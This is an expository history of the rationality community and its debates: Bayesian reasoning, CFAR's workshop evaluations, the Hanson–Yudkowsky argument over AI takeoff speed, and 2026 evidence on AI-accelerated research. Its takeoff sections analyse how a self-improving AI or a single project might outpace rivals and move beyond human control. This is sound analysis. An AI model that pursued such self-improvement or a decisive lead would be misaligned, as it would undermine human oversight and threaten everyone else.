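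Other essays explained mathematics that Yudkowsky needed for his research. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Lob's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presented a result in logic about systems at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky saw this as an obstacle to a self-improving AI, because the AI would try to confirm that its next version will reason reliably, and the next version uses the same kind of proof.

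### Bayes' theorem and the mammogram

Yudkowsky used an example about breast cancer to explain how to revise a belief. Of the women aged forty who take part in routine screening, 1% have the disease. The test detects 80% of the cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the healthy women. The problem is to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Yudkowsky reports that only about 15% of doctors get this right, and that most put the answer between 70% and 80%.

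The easiest way to find the answer is to imagine 10,000 women:

1. Of these women, 100 have cancer. The test finds 80 of them and misses 20.
2. The other 9,900 are healthy. The test wrongly flags about 950 and clears about 8,950.
3. Altogether 1,030 women get a positive result, and 80 of them have cancer.
4. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 80 ÷ 1,030, or about 7.8%.

Bayes' theorem does the same calculation with probabilities. The upright bar means "given":

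P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ [P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

= 0.80 × 0.01 ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

Doctors who answer 80% confuse the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result. Doctors do better when the problem is stated in numbers of women rather than percentages. In the clearest version, 46% of them answered correctly.

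The 1% is the *prior* probability, which the doctor should assign before the test. A positive result is about eight times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds of cancer by the same factor, from 1:99 to about 1:12. A positive result would leave the odds unchanged if the test also flagged 80% of healthy women, and would raise the probability of cancer to 99.988% if it flagged only one healthy woman in a million.

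A negative result also counts as evidence. Of the 8,970 women who get one, 20 have cancer, so the probability of cancer falls to about 0.2%. Before the test, there is a 10.3% chance that the probability will rise to 7.8% and an 89.7% chance that it will fall to 0.2%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 1%. If one result would support a view, the opposite result must weaken it, so nobody can plan a test that will only confirm their view. Yudkowsky thought this was what the philosopher Karl Popper had got right when he insisted that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

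The method is harder to apply to AI. Medical studies can supply all three percentages for the mammogram problem, but there are no such data on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. In the essay, Yudkowsky jokes that one should never ask where priors come from, then explains that priors are true or false like any other belief and can be checked against reality. There is very little to check them against when an event is unique, so two careful Bayesians can disagree enormously about AI without either making a calculation error.

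### Where the ideas came from

Most of this material came from other people. The research on biases is largely the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Yudkowsky recommended a collection they co-edited as a "terrifying volume" about human error. He learned to treat probability as an extension of logic from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who also coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own uncertainty for a property of the world. Richard Feynman contributed the ideal of a scientist who works hard not to fool himself and distrusts memorised phrases. The distinction between map and territory came from Korzybski. Yudkowsky mainly combined these ideas, illustrated them vividly and applied them to AI.

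In a preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had done many things in the essays "completely wrong". He thought his largest mistake was not realising that practising these methods is harder than learning the theory.

### Scott Alexander's doubts

Readers began to ask for results within weeks of LessWrong's opening. In April 2009 Scott Alexander, who later wrote the community's best-known blog, took up the question in *Extreme Rationality*. He had no doubt that being sensible is useful, but he questioned how much people gain from techniques that go beyond the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. Another member had asked readers how these techniques had improved their lives, and only a handful had answered. Alexander had gained a great deal of clarity, but he couldn't think of any practical benefit apart from some help in social situations.

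He guessed that the correlation between such training and success in life was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields like finance. A correlation of 0.1 would account for only 1% of the differences between people. He offered several explanations:

- People often know what they should do and lack the willpower to do it, so better decisions don't help them.
- Most people already think quite clearly about practical matters such as business, and save their wilder ideas for politics and religion.
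- Many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning, just as studying calculus doesn't make anyone good at pool.
- Success also depends on height, social skills, luck and much else.

Korzybski's followers had studied reasoning intensively too, but they hadn't produced an unusual number of geniuses. Alexander also tracked his own decisions for a few days, noting how often he used the techniques and whether he did what he had decided. He almost never used them, and when he did, he didn't reliably act on the decision.

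One commenter replied that people make predictably bad decisions all the time, and that many train for years to get a well-paid job without looking up the average pay or their odds of getting it. That is true, but looking up a salary takes only the ordinary good sense that Alexander had already agreed was useful. A better reply is that Alexander was measuring practical success, while Yudkowsky wanted people who could judge an unfamiliar danger that gives no feedback until it is too late, an ability that is much harder to measure.

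### The studies that failed to replicate

Some of the psychology that was popular when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences turned out to be wrong. Psychologists believed that slight cues, or "primes", could have large effects on behaviour. In a famous study from 1996, students who had read words that suggest old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked more slowly down a corridor. When other researchers repeated the study in 2012 with automatic timers, the effect disappeared. Yudkowsky had written in 2007 that irrelevant information contaminates people's judgement through priming.

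Failed replications have done limited damage to the Sequences. In 2014 a group of 36 laboratories published the results of their attempts to reproduce thirteen psychological effects. They found strong evidence for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and none for two priming effects. Critics also mention "power poses", which were supposed to make people more confident, but researchers published that finding in 2010, after Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences.

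Readers could have used Bayes' theorem to judge how far to trust surprising findings in psychology. Suppose that 10% of the surprising effects psychologists test are real, that a study detects a real effect half the time, and that it reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Out of 1,000 such studies, 50 would find a real effect and 45 would report one that doesn't exist, so a published positive result would be only about 53% likely to be true. Many rationalists trusted such findings much more than that.

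### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to put the theory into practice. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012 as a spin-off of the Singularity Institute, and it held about 60 workshops between then and early 2020. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*, a discussion with readers, staff quoted an admission from a 2013 fundraising post that the first workshops had worked only for people who had read the Sequences. By then a police officer and a Spanish teacher had attended and were happy with what they learned.

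CFAR's teaching focused less on probability than a reader of the Sequences might expect. *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, an essay from inside the organisation, describes many of its techniques as ways of coordinating fast, intuitive thinking with slow, explicit reasoning. For example, someone who knows that talking to a stranger is safe but still feels afraid has to find a way to convince the frightened part of themselves. In one exercise, participants spent five timed minutes trying to solve an important problem they had noticed.

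In 2012, CFAR ran a randomised trial with about 50 participants. It randomly chose which of them could attend a workshop, then surveyed both groups about a year later. Those who attended had become more emotionally stable and more confident that they could solve problems. But with so few people and so many questions, some of the differences may have been due to chance. CFAR hadn't written up the full results by December 2015, when a staff member, Dan Keys, admitted that this was a mistake.

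The main evaluation is a larger study without a control group. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared people's answers shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. The workshops took place between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Keys left out a control group because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year.

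He expressed the changes as effect sizes. An effect size of 0.3 means the average score rose by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the original group to its 62nd percentile. These are some of the 24 results.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
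| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Puzzle that tests reasoning by cases | 0.19 | No |
| Social support | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 changes were statistically significant, and chance alone would usually produce about one, so the way these people described themselves had changed. It is less clear that the workshop caused this, or that their behaviour changed as much as their answers.

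All thirteen significant results come from participants' self-reports. Keys singled out two questions where the workshop might have taught people which answer was desirable: whether they plan for obstacles, and whether their emotions help them. These questions belong to the two measures with the largest effects. Income, which people are less likely to deceive themselves about, didn't change. Some alumni said the best thing about CFAR was the company of other alumni, but neither social support nor satisfaction with friendships rose significantly.

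Keys also checked whether the people who dropped out had biased the results. If they hadn't changed at all, the true effects would be about 69% as large as the measured ones. He thought that estimate was too pessimistic, because people who answered only after reminders had improved about as much as most of the others. Improvement also didn't grow with the time between the two surveys, which counts against the idea that participants were simply maturing.

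Keys had less evidence against another explanation, that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered anyway. Participants' sense of being stuck in life fell by 0.31, as would be expected if this were true. He asked five colleagues whether participants tended to come at a high or a low point in their lives. Their answers averaged close to neutral, but all five stressed that they were guessing.

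The study found no evidence that the workshops reduced bias, the programme's original aim. Dan Keys tested for three biases but couldn't detect any of them in his sample, even before the workshop, so he had no way to measure an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of a different group asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keys wrote elsewhere that there is no definitive measure of a person's rationality, and that he used the standard psychological scales mainly to check that the workshops were having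 some effect.

CFAR had clearer success at bringing people into AI safety. In 2015 it ran a three-week summer programme for prospective researchers, with money from MIRI. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the funder Open Philanthropy judged the programme relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI but saw only limited improvement in the rest of CFAR's work. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk from AI. The critics' description of rationality teaching as recruitment fits this period much better than 2003.

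CFAR's best example of the programme's influence is Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who attended in 2015 and joined MIRI that December. CFAR credits him with most of the work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. But Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student, so he might have joined without the programme. Nobody can observe what alumni would have done otherwise, a difficulty CFAR (2017) acknowledged in its report on their achievements.

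Participants and staff made more modest claims for the teaching itself. One commenter in *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact*, a discussion of the workshops, thought they were good for the people who attended but did "somewhat poorly" on CFAR's main goals. In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She guessed that it had run into much the same obstacles as many other self-help movements.

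## The dispute over how fast AI would outgrow us, 1998 to 2026

The community's longest argument about AI was over *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It was also a hard test of the community's methods, because Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed for years even though both thought in probabilities and took superintelligence seriously. People can notice and correct mistakes during a takeoff that lasts for decades, but probably not during one that lasts for a weekend. After a takeoff that fast, whoever runs the first superintelligence may end up with more power than the rest of the world combined.

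### The Extropians' discussion of 1998

The best early record of the argument comes from September 1998. Thirteen of the people Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge's idea of the Singularity wrote comments on it. Vinge answered them, and Hanson then opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropians list for two weeks. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued there about whether progress would become enormously fast and, separately, whether people could hope to understand what came afterwards.

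Hal Finney doubted the second claim. People often said that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, but insects manage quite well around people. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is thinking, but it treats the person as a large animal to avoid, which is often good enough. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about far greater minds. That is only limited reassurance, since a butterfly cannot foresee that somebody will plough up its meadow.

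Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress depends on the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he checked this against history. Growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had then become vastly faster without speeding up growth much. Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and concluded that the economy would then double about every two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had described.

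Vinge was less committed than his readers expected. He distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft" one and ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them that week. A very hard takeoff, arising from large numbers of small connected processes, came first. The second was no Singularity at all, in which people never learned to manage such complex software. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into one global system. Hanson had hoped to pin down a definite theory but gave up. As far as he could tell, "singularity" only meant that big changes would come once superhuman minds existed.

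He then turned to Yudkowsky, whose essay "Staring into the Singularity" contained the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It runs as follows:

1. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years.
2. Once the researchers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes two years of *their* time. They now think twice as fast, so only one year passes on the calendar.
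3. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.
4. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which computing speed is infinite.

Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the improvement of computers had not sped up to match. He added that no one would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. He thought the feedback was real but saw no reason for it to be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

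Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a forecast. He then made a bolder forecast, saying he thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a research effort the size of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow "between one hour and one year later". On the same day he posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which everyone trusts his own field above all others and they are still debating in the last verse.

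### UberTool, Engelbart and the debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky took turns posting about takeoff on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. The economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the nickname for a very fast takeoff.

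Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep them secret while they improve, until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do improve one another, he argued, but such bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

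The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. Engelbart had the right invention, saw very early what it was good for, and led a skilled team for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in a single demonstration. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

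Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the example, because Engelbart's tools helped human brains without changing them, and the brains still did most of the work. Suppose that typing, filing and looking things up take a fifth of an engineer's day. Tools that cut that time to zero would make the engineer only a quarter more productive, and the improvement would stop there. But an AI that redesigns itself improves the part that does the redesigning. This is *recursive self-improvement*, and he expected it to take an AI far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours.

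Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago stadium in 1942. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died out. Once the team had added enough uranium and graphite, each neutron led to about 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The last layer of the pile looked like the others. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might similarly gain little from its own improvements for years and then cross a threshold. He thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, because a steady climb at a pace comfortable for people would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

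Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Natural selection didn't work any faster on the ancestors of humans than on other animals, and a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans went to the Moon. He inferred that modest improvements in a mind's design can lead to enormous gains in what it can do. Hanson's side could object that a person raised alone in a forest wouldn't get to the Moon either. Much of the gap comes from language and from knowledge that people pass on, which looks more like Hanson's community of tool builders than like a single improving brain.

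### The cruxes

Hanson also expected rapid change. The human economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a few weeks and a few months. He thought the most likely cause was uploading, which he called brain emulation, and he expected many firms and countries to share in the growth.

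Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about whether change would accelerate than about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. That is a large difference between forecasts, but it should matter less when deciding what to do, because even a 1% chance of one machine taking over the world would justify a good deal of precaution. Hanson agreed that some people should be working on Friendly AI.

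Hanson listed the conditions that decide how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the others. A firm's lead shrinks when rivals can copy it, when everyone uses the same standards, and when the leader has to buy parts from other firms. It grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices. Early life on Earth was an extreme case, in which one form seems to have eliminated all the others. The leads in farming and industry were much smaller, mainly, Hanson thought, because information had become easier to copy.

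Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a factor he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said this distinguished human brains, which took over, from Engelbart, who didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects would trade ideas as ordinary firms do. He argued that AIs with different designs might be unable to use one another's parts, and that a team hoping to be first to an enormous prize would have little reason to sell what it knows.

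Yudkowsky thought building an AI would depend mostly on a few deep insights into the design of minds. Hanson saw no sign of such decisive insights in the history of technology, and expected an AI to need a huge stock of particular knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984.

The underlying dispute was about evidence. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already proved themselves on past cases, such as those economists use to study growth. Yudkowsky objected that in every past case the minds behind the growth had stayed the same, so the old curves couldn't be used to predict what happens once the minds change too. He was right about that, but it left him with a theory that nobody could check before the event, and such a theory deserves less confidence. Neither man had changed his mind much by the end of the debate.

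### The 2011 debate and the 2013 paper

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Both men lost votes, and Hanson finished ahead by 33 to 32. He counted this as a win, but warned that he probably deserved little credit for it, because people who defend unusual positions tend to gain in such debates.

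Two years later Yudkowsky restated the problem in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central question as the returns on *cognitive reinvestment*. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, and any of these lets it think more. The returns are how much more thinking it can do after each round.

In the report, Yudkowsky tried to estimate this from several kinds of history, including the growth of human ancestors' brains, the progress of computer chips and the strength of chess programs. He also used a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a crowd of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky argued from the game that adding more ordinary minds is a poor substitute for having a better one, so we may underestimate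 what better researchers would achieve if we judge by the slow gains from a growing population of researchers. But a crowd is at a disadvantage in chess because every move depends on one shared plan, whereas much scientific work is easier to divide.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which past observations would rule it out. He didn't claim that the evidence settled the matter. His proposal was a concession to Hanson's demand for testable concepts, and it made the disagreement easier to state mathematically.

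### Why a single exponent matters so much

The following equation is the writer's own illustration and comes from neither man. Let *I* be an AI's ability, measured by how much it can contribute to AI research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^k

The constant *c* sets the initial pace and stands for everything outside the loop, such as money, chips and human researchers. The exponent *k* is the return on ability, so doubling *I* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^k. Smarter researchers raise *k*, while running out of easy problems lowers it.

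With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1 a year, the solution is I = e^(ct) when *k* = 1 and I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k)) for any other *k*.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Ability after 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| Ability after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | No finite value |
| Time to the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
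| Time from there to the second | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |

All three start at the same pace and differ only moderately after five years. When *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *k* is 1, doublings come at regular intervals, which is the exponential growth Sullivan expected in 1998. When *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until the formula reaches infinity. Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, corresponds to *k* = 2. No real machine can reach infinity, so *k* would have to fall at some point, but by then the machine might be far beyond human control.

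The same exponent affects whether one project pulls away from a second that starts a year later and learns nothing from it. With *k* = 0.5, the leader is about 7% ahead after ten years, and its advantage keeps shrinking. With *k* = 1, it stays about 10% ahead. With *k* = 2, it is twice as able as the second after nine years and eleven times as able after 9.9. Hanson would object that the second project does learn from the first. If ideas leak quickly enough, the gap may stay small however large *k* is.

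Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode looks too strong. With *k* = 1.1, the explosion takes a hundred years to arrive, and for decades before it the growth would be hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. The value of *k* determines whether there is an explosion, but predicting when it would happen also requires knowing *c*.

### What AI research looks like in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, so people can measure part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had to imagine. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and one useful measure is its *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts. A model with a loss of 0.99 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and a loss of 0.76 reduces that number to about 2.1.

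In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

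Yudkowsky's theory would predict a curve that bends like this, but a rise in *c* would bend it too. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reached a similar view from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the results of a backlog of human work arrived within a few months. This seems to be the best explanation of the 2026 bend so far, and it leaves *k* unknown.

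Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still improved greatly, through later stages of training in which they learned to reason at length. Kaplan (2026) made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published the loss curve of Anthropic, the company he co-founded.

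The evidence for feedback is stronger at Anthropic. METR investigated the company from inside and found that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own research probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

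Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made the same advance as OpenAI, but later. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so about a year later. Nobody credited the earlier jump to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. A single doubling at each company looks more like a one-time gain than a runaway process. However, METR's researchers had much better access than nostalgebraist, and a company could get a one-time gain and some feedback at the same time.

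So far, experiments on single research tasks favour Hanson. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

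METR (2026) took a different approach, defining an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and AI get the same improvement for the same money. AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour, though this figure is very uncertain. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Further gains were hard to find because the models started from a record that had already been through 78 rounds of improvement.

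Forecasts of takeoff have also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Naam compared prominent forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the gap was widening. This is good evidence about messy everyday work, but weaker evidence about research, where one success in five attempts can be very valuable.

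Researchers now argue directly about returns. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines how some new methods help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times as much computing power. Part of what looks like progress in ideas would then depend on bigger computers, and an AI that improved only its software would gain less from each round of improvement than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks this lowers the chance of an intelligence explosion only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress, and he has asked them to publish data that would test this.

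### How capable AI came to be built

Hanson was closer to right about how AI would develop. Large companies, not a small team with a secret insight, built today's leading systems. They used enormous amounts of computing power and text written by millions of people, so Hanson was right that a capable AI would need a great deal of knowledge. Progress also came largely in small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants built openly on one another's work, and 82 separate improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each.

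Competitors have also stayed fairly close. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, near that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Microsoft, a longtime OpenAI partner, isn't a typical rival.

Yudkowsky correctly expected engineers to build artificial minds before anyone emulated a human brain. Hanson had expected emulations first, and nobody has made one. Hanson was also wrong about projects like Cyc, because writing facts by hand was not the way to give a computer knowledge. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how general AI systems would be, since one training method, applied to one kind of network, produced systems that can write software, prove theorems and discuss law. Earlier, in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules alone and, after three days of playing against itself, beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.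 Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a simple design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, and that broad abilities might still need many separate tools.

However, Yudkowsky misjudged how advanced AI would be built. In 2008 he scorned neural networks because he thought people couldn't build intelligence without understanding it. Developers have since built very capable systems that they understand poorly. In 1998 he had also claimed that no advance outside his own field was necessary, but the growth of computing power proved indispensable.

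The evidence partly supports both Finney and Vinge on predictability. A model's loss has been a good guide to its general strength, but OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Its models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve.

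None of this tests his central claim, which is about what happens once AI can do all AI research without people. Progress could be gradual up to that point and sudden after it, just as Fermi's pile grew layer by layer before it reached the threshold. Gradual progress does make it less likely that one project will get there while everyone else is far behind. But if returns are high, a lead of a few months could still grow into a decisive one.

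In 2008 Yudkowsky mentioned that other people thought more than he did about competitors joining together to limit one another's power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has now proposed something similar. Developers would agree on limits for loss and other measures, and would not go beyond them until they had better ways to understand and monitor what their models do. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but thought loss alone would be a poor limit, because it doesn't reflect gains from later training.

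## How LessWrong gathered and kept a community

On 10 December 2008, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about takeoff, someone registered lesswrong.com. Overcoming Bias had many readers but few contributors, whereas any reader of LessWrong could become a contributor. The test version opened on 26 February 2009 for comments only. In a notice quoted in *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky said he wanted to see whether the site was stable and how voting and threaded replies would affect the tone of the comments. Members could write posts from 5 March, and a week later the site had its own wiki.

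Newcomers to LessWrong could read the essays that Yudkowsky had brought over from Overcoming Bias before they posted, and older members could link to them when a familiar question came up again. SL4 had no such collection, and its members had grown tired of repeating themselves. Yudkowsky recruited some of LessWrong's first users from SL4.

### Karma and the ban on discussing AI

The site worked much like Reddit. Members voted posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, helped determine how prominently each one appeared. Authors also accumulated karma from everything they had written. Yudkowsky had vetted subscribers to the Singularitarian list himself, but LessWrong required no application and relied on readers' votes to sort contributions.

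Readers can't tell from a single vote whether the voter found a comment well argued or merely agreed with it, and in 2022 the site added a separate vote for agreement. Some users also abused their votes. In July 2014 a moderator banned a user called Eugine_Nier for harassing certain members by downvoting their comments in bulk. He apparently came back under another name within months. In December 2015 another user lost his account for retaliatory downvoting, and a year later the site temporarily switched off all downvotes.

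For its first two months, until the end of April 2009, LessWrong also asked members on its About page to avoid discussing the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The stated reason was "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". Yudkowsky had just spent weeks on AI at Overcoming Bias, and at least one member thought the rule was a response to that. Members joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and, as LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* explains, sometimes about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the Singularity Institute. The written rule didn't mention the institute.

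The rule probably helped the site attract people who cared about reasoning but had no interest in AI. It also held back useful discussion of AI. In a thread where members listed opinions that most of the site would reject, one predicted that logic and deduction would be "almost irrelevant" to AI, which would rely on large-scale induction, statistics and memorisation. That is a fair description of the language models that came a decade later, and a better forecast than Yudkowsky's. Another member thanked him and told him that such topics had to wait until May. Someone else suggested a sister site for AI, built with the same software. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, thought the idea worth considering, and the community got such a site nine years later.

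### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

Yudkowsky's most effective advertisement for the site was a work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in chapters from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at wizard school determined to study magic by experiment.

The story teaches the same material as the essays. In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and invites her to test other sets of three before she guesses it. She tries sets that rise by two, hears "yes" each time, and announces the wrong rule. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. She had tested only examples that she expected to fit, so her tests could not have shown her the mistake. A reader who enjoyed this could follow the story's pointers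 to LessWrong and find the essay on the same error.

In Scott Alexander's surveys of the site's readers, 196 respondents had come through the story in 2011 (18% of the total), 262 in 2012 (22%) and 400 in 2013 (24%). By 2012 the story had brought in as many respondents as Overcoming Bias, and nearly twice as many as personal friends had. It also reached people the site otherwise missed. In 2011, a third of the women had come through it, compared with 17% of the men.

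In 2012, 56% of survey respondents had read every chapter of the story published by then, while about a quarter had read nearly all of the essays in the Sequences. These figures exclude people who followed a link to the site but didn't stay. It is also unclear from them how many of the 400 would have found the site another way.

The story also brought in a few donors. MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the organisation, and four named the story. Even four such donors mattered because MIRI depended on a few large gifts.

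### Meetups and shared houses

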